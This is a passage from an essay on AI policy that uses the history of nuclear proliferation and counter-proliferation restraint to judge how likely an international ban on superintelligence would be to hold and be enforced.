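The nuclear record is also less encouraging by the standard a ban on superintelligence would have to meet. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, an average of one new nuclear state every 14 years, though South Africa later gave its weapons up. The world has survived these failures, but under premise 5 it would not survive even one failure of a ban on superintelligence. If countries broke the ban at the same average rate, it would have about a 6% chance of lasting 40 years.

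Supporters of a ban can reply that the comparison is unfair, because a bomb helps to protect the government that owns it. North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons in war, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that even hostile leaders avoid destroying themselves. Leaders who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone would not build one for protection, but those who expected to control it would see it much as North Korea sees its bombs, as protection that other countries want to deny them.

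Mowshowitz argues instead that North Korea gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Larger countries have benefited from similar restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back in both cases, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

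Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed country to make it give up its weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their bombs, whereas a ban on superintelligence would also bind the countries enforcing it. If the United States or China decided that it could control a superintelligence after all, the other would have to enforce the ban against a country with enough nuclear weapons to destroy it.
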